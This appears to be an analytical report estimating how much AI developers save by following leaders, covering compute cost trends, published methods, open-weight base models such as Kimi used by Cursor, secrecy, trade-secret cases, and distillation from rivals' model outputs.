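- Chips became about ten times cheaper for the same number of operations, which brings $50,000 down to $5,000.
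- Karpathy needed about three times fewer operations, thanks to better training text and fewer repeated passes over it. That brings the cost to about $1,670.
- The remaining factor of about 2.5 may come from keeping the chips busier, or from errors in the other figures. The inputs could be wrong by as much as a factor of four.

### How much cheaper does a capability get each year?

Anyone who waits benefits from cheaper chips and better methods. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

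Estimates of how fast chips improve are fairly close together. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and about 1.5-fold according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). RAND's figure is a doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year.

The rate for methods is far less certain. Researchers measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate, based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate covers only general training, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

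More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and their co-authors used families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and credited the rest of the improvement among frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but the factor ranges from one to 50 depending on which Llama family they use. They left out distilled models because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute behind the stronger model it learned from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten each year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of two to 50. Tadepalli (2026) also notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by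 an order of magnitude.

These estimates mostly concern how fast methods improve at the frontier. A follower may care more about how fast the compute requirement falls for a level that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk organization MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), estimates this second rate by tracking the least compute that had been enough to reach each of 12 levels on an index of benchmark scores. That amount fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level and about 60 on a weighted average.

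The individual results range from about two times a year for one level to 30,000 for another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 caused the high numbers. Both models are widely thought to have used a lot of compute for their ability, so they are easy to match with less. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand, including that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Overall, MIRI expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of two to 200.

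The rate also seems to depend on model size. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than a modern training run uses, so the effect at the frontier is an extrapolation.

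GPT-2 fits this pattern. The cost of reproducing it fell 600-fold over seven years. If chips improved by 1.4 times a year, they account for about a tenfold fall. Better methods would account for the rest, improving by only about 1.8 times a year, well below the estimates for larger models.

### Subtracting the trend

To estimate what a follower gained beyond the benefit of waiting, divide the apparent saving by the saving that the trends would have produced anyway:

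remaining factor = (leader's cost / follower's cost) / (h × a)^t

Here h is the yearly improvement in chips, a is the yearly improvement in methods, and t is the number of years between the two training runs. If the costs are in FLOP instead of dollars, h drops out.

For OPT-175B, with h = 1.4, a = 2.8 and t = 1.9, the trends alone would have made GPT-3's capability about 13 times cheaper. Meta's final run was only seven times cheaper, so the remaining factor is about a half, which means Meta paid roughly twice what the trends imply.

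One likely reason is that Meta copied GPT-3's design as well as its capability. DeepMind's work on balancing model size and data, published in March 2022, came too late for OPT-175B. Cottier calculates that a developer using it could have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute, by training a model of 15 billion parameters on four times as much text. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that later in 2022 the start-up MosaicML advertised a model with GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original price. This tenfold reduction also falls short of the trend, which implies a reduction of at least 15 times by then, so the assumed rates may be too high for this case.

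R1 is a harder case because the time between its training run and o1's is unclear. If Epoch AI's assumptions are right, most of o1's compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Most of R1's went into V3, which DeepSeek released seven months later. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* also notes, in comparing V3 with GPT-4o, that seven months is a long time in AI. The gap between o1's preview and R1's release is four months. The table shows how much of the apparent tenfold saving remains after adjusting for the time gap.

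| Assumed yearly fall in compute | Remaining factor after 4 months | Remaining factor after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (general training, 2012–2023) | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 6× (frontier models) | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 10× (best guess with post-training) | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 16× (catching up, median) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 60× (catching up, average) | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The adjustment in the last two rows is too large. It divides by the rate of catching up, which already includes the effects of copying and distillation, so it removes part of what we want to measure. Those rows do show that R1's low compute was not extraordinary for a model catching up with an existing one.

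With the first three rates and the seven-month gap, a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 remains, but not all of it should be attributed to copying. If o1 took half as much compute as Epoch AI guessed, the range drops to 1.3 to 2.6. Some of the remainder may come from DeepSeek's own inventions. Below the frontier, developers' private techniques matter about as much for efficiency as shared progress, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026).

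Another reason to doubt the tenfold figure is that Epoch AI judged DeepSeek's methods to be about six months behind those of the leading American companies when DeepSeek released V3. That would put them roughly level with the methods behind GPT-4o, so the two models should have needed similar amounts of compute for similar results. Epoch AI either underestimated how advanced DeepSeek's methods were or overestimated how much compute OpenAI used.

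Dividing the yearly rate for catching up by the yearly rate for frontier progress gives another rough estimate of how much copying helps. If catching up gets 16 times cheaper each year and frontier methods improve by six to ten times, followers gain an extra factor of about 1.6 to 2.7 for each year they wait. But the two rates were estimated using different models and benchmarks, and their error ranges overlap almost completely. The frontier rate also includes some copying, because leading developers learn from one another, so dividing by it understates how much copying helps.

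All these calculations compare final training runs, so they miss most of what a follower saves by not having to search for a method that works. Reasoning models show how much such comparisons can leave out. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA. DeepSeek got that gain without having to show first that the approach worked. But o1 and R1 both use the approach, so comparing their compute doesn't reveal the gain.

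Measuring how much a follower saves on search requires records of what it spent before its final run, which few developers publish. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that also tried to replicate GPT-3, did report that about a third of its compute went to preliminary work and the rest to the final run. That is a far smaller share for exploration than in Denain and Wu's figures, though one of EleutherAI's leading researchers told Cottier that the team had already trained similar models and had probably been a bit lucky. The resulting model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and performed worse.

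## How do methods reach followers through papers, leaks, staff and downloadable models?

EleutherAI could keep its experiments short partly because OpenAI had published the hyperparameters it used for GPT-3. These are settings such as the number of layers in the model and how far each batch of text shifts the weights, and finding good values takes many trial runs. EleutherAI judged such a search infeasible for a model with 20 billion parameters, so it used OpenAI's values as a guide. Cottier's best guess is that this shortened the project by two weeks, with a 90% interval of zero to six weeks.

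### Papers and software

Cottier also estimated that a developer replicating a model like GPT-3 saves about 8% of its total compute (90% interval: 1% to 20%) if it knows all the original hyperparameters. For GPT-3, that is about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). An 8% saving is a copying gain of only 1.09, because the follower still pays for the final run and most of its tests.

Published software mainly saves engineers' time. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the largest version of Nvidia's A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, and training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone. Developers therefore have to split the model across many chips, and software that does this while keeping every chip busy is hard to write. OpenAI kept its software private. Nvidia released its own, Megatron-LM, in September 2019 and later extended it to models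 of GPT-3's size. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international research project BigScience all built on it.

A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do it with Nvidia's code and enough money. The code is free, but users still have to rent the chips. Nvidia benefits from releasing it because free training software encourages people to use its chips. The company did not release the weights of the model it had trained with the code.

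The value of published code depends on how good the follower's own engineers are. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had released GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner (range one to six months) and Meta only two weeks sooner (range one to six weeks). Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time, while Meta had experienced staff. Gathering and cleaning training text took EleutherAI roughly another four weeks. EleutherAI then published the collection as The Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. All these figures are Cottier's own judgements, informed by interviews and project records.

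### Publicity

Most developers of GPT-3-class models extended their own earlier models, using whatever others had published, rather than setting out to copy GPT-3. The most useful information for them was that larger models were worth the money.

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months (range 5 to 17) earlier than researchers would have expected. The estimate is rough because it averages two readings of the trend in training compute and one researcher's offhand remark. Interest in GPT-3 rose most sharply when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter, some weeks after the paper had made the technical details public. This suggests that a company can keep its method secret and still spur its rivals by selling access to the model. But Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge.

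### Rumours, staff and stolen documents

Some information gets out before a company announces it. A magazine article from early 2020 seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or preliminary work on it, 11 months before OpenAI presented it.

Employees who change firms can bring much more knowledge than a rumour would, but it is hard to trace. One researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 told Cottier that DeepMind colleagues began scaling up language models soon afterwards, months before the GPT-3 paper. The researcher said they wanted the models for safety research, so the timing alone doesn't show that knowledge from OpenAI prompted the work.

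Staff movement explains little of DeepSeek's progress. Its technical team seems to have studied and worked almost entirely in China, according to CSIS. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI thinks pay is part of the reason. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

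Companies and prosecutors also allege outright theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors said Ding took chip blueprints and information about the hardware and software with which Google's data centres train large models. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the theft verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day and must pay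 nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets, but the verdict does not establish that any Chinese developer used them to train a model. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them", never transferred them and never tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

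American companies make similar accusations against each other. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs there. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI had "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The judge ruled on the complaint, so no trial tested whether the employees took anything. Neither case gives a figure for what a follower saved.

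### Starting from someone else's base model

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, started from another company's model when it built Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Cursor trained the model further on text that consisted mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a replica of its own product. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores, all from Cursor's own tests:

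| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the starting point) | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

Cursor's Composer 2 was almost as good at programming as one of the best American models of the time. Its improvement over Kimi K2.5 is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. In Moonshot's own test, K2.5 scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would mean that Composer 2 barely improved on it there.

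Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor supplied the other three quarters, for a copying gain of 1.33. Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base, but Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026). That lowers the gain to 1.18, because a free base model saves a smaller share of the total when the developer adds more training.

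The saving was also small in dollars. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, about 1.75 times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, that would cost about $10 million. Cursor's revenue was about $167 million a month at the time, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese commentary on American companies that use Chinese models.

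The price of one training run therefore probably didn't stop Cursor from making its own base model. Starting from Kimi also let it avoid months of work, hiring a team experienced in general training, and running the experiments behind the final run. If Moonshot, like Z.ai, puts about an eighth of its R&D compute into final runs, it spent about seven dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar spent on K2.5's final run, although some of that compute served other models too.

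Open-weight models can also make a developer's own experiments cheaper. Cursor used a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to test whether additional general training on code would improve results after reinforcement learning, so it did not have to run the test on a trillion-parameter model. It gave the Qwen3 model three different amounts of extra training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code went on to earn higher rewards.

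Chinese developers also start from other companies' models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of R1 made from Meta's Llama, an American model, as well as the small Qwen version. By 2026 much of this reuse was by American companies building on Chinese models. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Chen's *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. One of Airbnb's customised Qwen models is an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

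In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that American companies choose Chinese models partly because no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The committees also found that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised compute. Chinese investors and taxpayers are in effect paying for part of the American companies' development.

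Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3, which gave it a practical reason to publish the weights. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

The supply of downloadable Chinese models may not last. The House committees say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). A company that loses access to new releases can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but they don't include the training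 data or the know-how to make a successor.

### Do followers gain more than leaders?

A spillover is knowledge that one developer pays for and another benefits from. Epoch AI argues that leaders copy too, so spillovers narrow a gap only if the follower gains more from them than the leader does.

Much depends on who publishes. For example, suppose a leader finds ten improvements to training in a year and a follower finds four, two of which the leader has also found.

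| Who publishes | Improvements the leader has | Improvements the follower has |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 4 |
| Only the follower | 12 | 4 |
| Only the leader | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

When both publish, the follower gains eight improvements and the leader gains two, because the developer that is behind has more to learn. But a leader that publishes nothing and reads what the follower publishes can widen its advantage. The real situation falls between the second row and the last, since leaders still reveal a lot through their products.

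DeepSeek's published methods are the best-known case of knowledge flowing from a follower. One of them, latent attention, reduces the memory a language model needs. To write each new token, a model uses information about all the earlier ones, normally stored as two long lists of numbers per token. With latent attention, it stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs the rest when needed. Kimi K2.5 uses this method, so Cursor's model, which is built on it, does too. Cursor's engineers also adapted the method to long documents that they had to split across several chips. The chips exchange only the compressed lists, which reduces the traffic between them.

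DeepSeek's other widely used method is GRPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a checker gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Because attempts are compared within the group, the developer doesn't need to train a second model to predict how well an attempt should do.

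Cursor adopted the group comparison but dropped the division by the standard deviation, a change other researchers had proposed. Suppose three attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while a fourth fails and earns 0. The failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. Now suppose all four succeed, but the last one loses 0.02 for poor style. Its advantage is also −1.73, so the algorithm penalizes a trivial flaw as heavily as a failure. Without the division, the two advantages are −0.75 and −0.015.

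Cursor also used DeepEP, DeepSeek's free software for moving data between chips. In return, Cursor helped write a fast attention program for the dimensions that DeepSeek's design uses. That program is now in a public software library that Chinese developers can also download.

Cursor did most of this work on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China. This supports Epoch AI's argument, because a company with better chips took a follower's model and methods and improved on them. But Cursor is also a follower in general-purpose AI, so its case is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic gain. CSIS reported in 2025 that American AI companies were adapting DeepSeek's techniques. It also found that American companies had already discovered some of those techniques independently and kept them private.

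Knowledge can also pass from an American company to a Chinese one and back to the United States. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has accused Moonshot of using covert methods to build K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Beijing calls such claims groundless. If the accusation is right, Harvey's model contains some of what Anthropic paid for, acquired through Moonshot.

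Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, while many others leave universities for the richest laboratories. Studies of other industries suggest that the total effect of spillovers is modest. In one study cited by Epoch AI, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when firms with similar technology raised their R&D by 10%. Epoch AI warns that this isn't directly comparable with a saving in compute.

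Followers probably learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them, but leaders still learn a good deal from followers, and a leader with ten times the compute can make more use of what it learns.

### Has secrecy slowed followers?

In the years around GPT-3, even companies that kept their models private usually described how they had made them. Cottier found that developers almost always published the hyperparameters of the GPT-3-class models in the study, although they didn't release training code for five of the nine. Companies published partly to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who like their work to be visible. In 2022, Cottier predicted that the three leading developers would be more closed in each following year than they were then, with 70% confidence for each year.

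OpenAI published neither the method nor the compute behind o1 in 2024, which fits the prediction. Competitors now lack even basic figures about each other's models. Cursor, for example, compared Composer 2 with closed American models on price rather than compute, because their makers don't disclose how much compute the models use.

Meta has also moved away from open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of them, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model private, at least at first. Some Chinese companies also withhold models. Alibaba, for example, publishes most of its models but not its best ones. Baidu, however, opened ERNIE 4.5 after the success of R1.

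This secrecy has not produced longer lags in the cases described so far. DeepMind, working from a detailed paper, took seven months to surpass GPT-3. An academic team with only an outline of AlphaFold 2 took about seven months to approach its performance. DeepSeek had less information than either, but previewed a reasoning model two months after OpenAI previewed o1. Secrecy about o1's method therefore delayed DeepSeek by at most two months, counting from OpenAI's announcement.

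Copying o1 was a smaller job than copying GPT-3, though, so the comparison is not a fair test of secrecy's effect. DeepSeek added reasoning to an existing base model for about $294,000, whereas GPT-3's followers had to do training runs larger than almost any before them. Less experienced developers may also have lost more time to secrecy than DeepSeek did, just as EleutherAI would have gained more than Meta from OpenAI's code.

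DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its method four months after OpenAI previewed o1. After that, other developers no longer needed OpenAI to explain its method. A leader that hides its method keeps it from weaker followers only until a stronger follower works it out and publishes it.

A leader gains more time by hiding the result as well as the method. A senior member of OpenAI later said that GPT-3 had existed for a long time before its paper came out and that the company had held the paper back for months. During those months, rivals had at most rumours to react to.

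## How much does training on a rival's outputs save?

Distillation works even when a leader keeps its method secret, because a follower needs only the answers that the leader's model gives to customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Anthropic didn't say how large either fraction is, and outsiders have only rough estimates.

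### Two techniques with one name

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. It relies on the fact that a language model gives a probability to every token it knows, and a program then draws one of them. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%. The developer trains one model, the student, to match all the probabilities of another, the teacher, by making this quantity as small as possible:

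loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In the current technique, the student is trained only on the token that the program drew, and the loss becomes −log p_student(drawn token). Over many draws, this averages out to the loss from the full probabilities, so the student learns the same thing from text, but more slowly. Melbourne would come up in about one draw in 50, whereas the full probabilities include it every time.

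Distillation originally meant training one model on another's full output probabilities. Commercial services don't give customers those probabilities, so the original technique can't be used to copy a rival's closed model, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better term for today's practice.

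A developer that owns the teacher can use either technique. The Swiss project behind the open model Apertus trained three small models on probabilities produced by its own 8-billion-parameter model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that this was two to ten times cheaper than training comparable small models in the usual way. The student with 1.5 billion parameters took a seventh of the compute of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size. But running the teacher to produce the probabilities took more compute than training that student. Counting all of the teacher's compute against that student alone would reduce the saving from sevenfold to 2.5-fold.

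Training the teacher took about eight times as much compute as the project used for all its work on the three students. A follower that trains on a rival's model does not need the compute to train the teacher.

### From a rival's answers to a finished model

Training on a rival's text usually involves five steps:

1. The developer prepares prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in large programs.
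2. It collects the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them if the teacher shows it.
3. It removes duplicates, mistakes and poor answers.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.
5. It improves the student further with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project in November 2024 that trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 10,750 examples in two languages. They assembled the examples by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o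 to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it. A team that included the food-delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents, using plans written by GPT-4o. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Reuters found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models as teachers.

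The teacher can also help without writing the text that the student learns to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists cleaning the training data and grading the student's attempts among the teacher's uses. Grading matters most for work that is hard to check, such as converting a large program into another language without breaking any features. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that the grading fed directly into a live reinforcement learning run.

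A model trained on a rival's outputs can learn much more when they include the reasoning as well as the final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model scored 0.76% before this training and only 3.43% after training on questions and final answers. Training on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised the score to between 52% and 55%. Part of that gain may come from learning to format answers as the test expects, which untuned models often fail to do. On the harder MATH problems, training on final answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, while training on worked solutions raised it to only 12% to 16%.

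A rival's outputs are less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage and that another model's text can't replace them.

Still, a rival's answers can make the reinforcement learning stage cheaper. With GRPO, the group-comparison method that DeepSeek published, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every reward equals the average. Suppose a student model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has about a 6% chance of containing a success, so roughly 15 groups in 16 are wasted. If fine-tuning on a rival's answers raises the success rate to one in 20, about 96% of groups contain a success.

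Training on a rival's outputs is useful but not essential. DeepSeek trained the reasoning model R1-Zero from its own base model with reinforcement learning alone, although the model's reasoning was hard to read.

### What R1's students kept

The best-known measurements come from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Epoch AI lists their scores, including those on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

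| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA Diamond, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. One likely reason is that a student can learn problem-solving methods by imitation, but a small model has less room for the facts that science questions require. Top scores on MATH were also close to the maximum, so the test couldn't measure how far the larger students still trailed R1.

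For a broad comparison, Epoch AI looks for a student model that keeps around 95% of its teacher's performance. The 7-billion-parameter student reaches that level on MATH with about a fifth of R1's active parameters, but even the largest student falls short on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

The savings in compute vary just as much. Epoch AI compared the students with models that had not learned from R1. The students needed several times less general training to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less to reach the same score on MATH. A developer that cares only about competition mathematics can therefore save far more than one that wants a good general assistant.

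The distillation itself was very cheap. By Epoch AI's count, R1's 800,000 training examples had around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total (CNAS gives 6.4 billion). Training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which would cost around $1,300 at V3's cost per operation. Buying that much text would cost $8,800 from R1, at $2.20 per million tokens, or $240,000 from o1, at $60 per million. A real project would cost more, because developers discard many answers and make several passes over the rest.

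These sums also leave out the student's general training, which DeepSeek didn't have to pay for because it could download Alibaba's Qwen for free. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, that took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

It isn't entirely clear which technique produced these results. Epoch AI says in one note that the student models learned from full probabilities, but its count of 800,000 examples fits training on text. If DeepSeek used text, a follower could do the same through any commercial service that shows its model's full reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so the method would have worked less well on o1. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of a teacher model's reasoning carry less information than the full reasoning but still help the student considerably.

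### From single benchmarks to a general saving

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient, even across a broad set of capabilities. The evidence is thin. One case is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that is a sixfold saving in training compute for a model of the same size. But the institute also made improvements unrelated to distillation, so Epoch AI treats the figure as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

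The sixfold figure also covers only Olmo 3's own training, not the computation used to produce synthetic data. Lambert, who worked on the model, says the team used millions of GPU-hours to produce that data, partly on the Frontier supercomputer, and didn't own enough chips to do it alone. When a developer buys the text from a commercial service, the price includes that computation.

If distillation made a follower's training three times as efficient, a leader with ten times the compute would still have a more than threefold effective advantage. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation it has found for how developers with little compute keep up, but guesses that distillation doesn't close the whole gap.

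Much of the gain seems to come from getting similar performance out of a smaller model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would normally spend 50 units of compute on general training, 40 on reinforcement learning and 10 on preparing examples and fine-tuning. If a rival's outputs save all of the preparation and fine-tuning and a quarter of the reinforcement learning, the total drops from 100 to 80, a copying gain of 1.25. If the outputs also let the developer use a model half the size, the total drops to 40, a gain of 2.5.

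A follower that wants the best possible model may not use a rival's outputs to save on model size. Whatever Moonshot gained from American models' outputs, its Kimi K3 still has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model in the world at its release, according to The Information.

### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in February 2026. In June it told two senators that between 22 April and 5 June, operators affiliated with Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but Anthropic's terms bar customers from training competing systems on Claude's output without permission.

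Anthropic counts exchanges, each made up of a request to Claude and Claude's reply. Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table uses that guess for all four companies.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
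| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, tool use, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The description of Alibaba's aims comes from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which cautions that all the counts are Anthropic's allegations and are minimums covering different periods. The counts also cover only Claude. According to CNAS, Google reported a separate campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming the company responsible.

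Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. They might contain nearly as many tokens as the set used to train the Qwen students on R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek divided them among several purposes. The MiniMax total is large by any standard. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. Alibaba's total probably exceeds even that, unless it discarded most of the text.

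Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

All this would have been cheap for companies of this size. At an assumed average of $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million. That is at most about 2% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for MiniMax's R&D compute over one year.

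Training on the text also takes little compute. One pass over 400 billion tokens with a model like R1 takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP, only 2% of what R1's training took. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because extraction on this scale "requires access to advanced chips". A chip shortage would hardly limit the fine-tuning, but it would limit the general training before it and the reinforcement learning after it.

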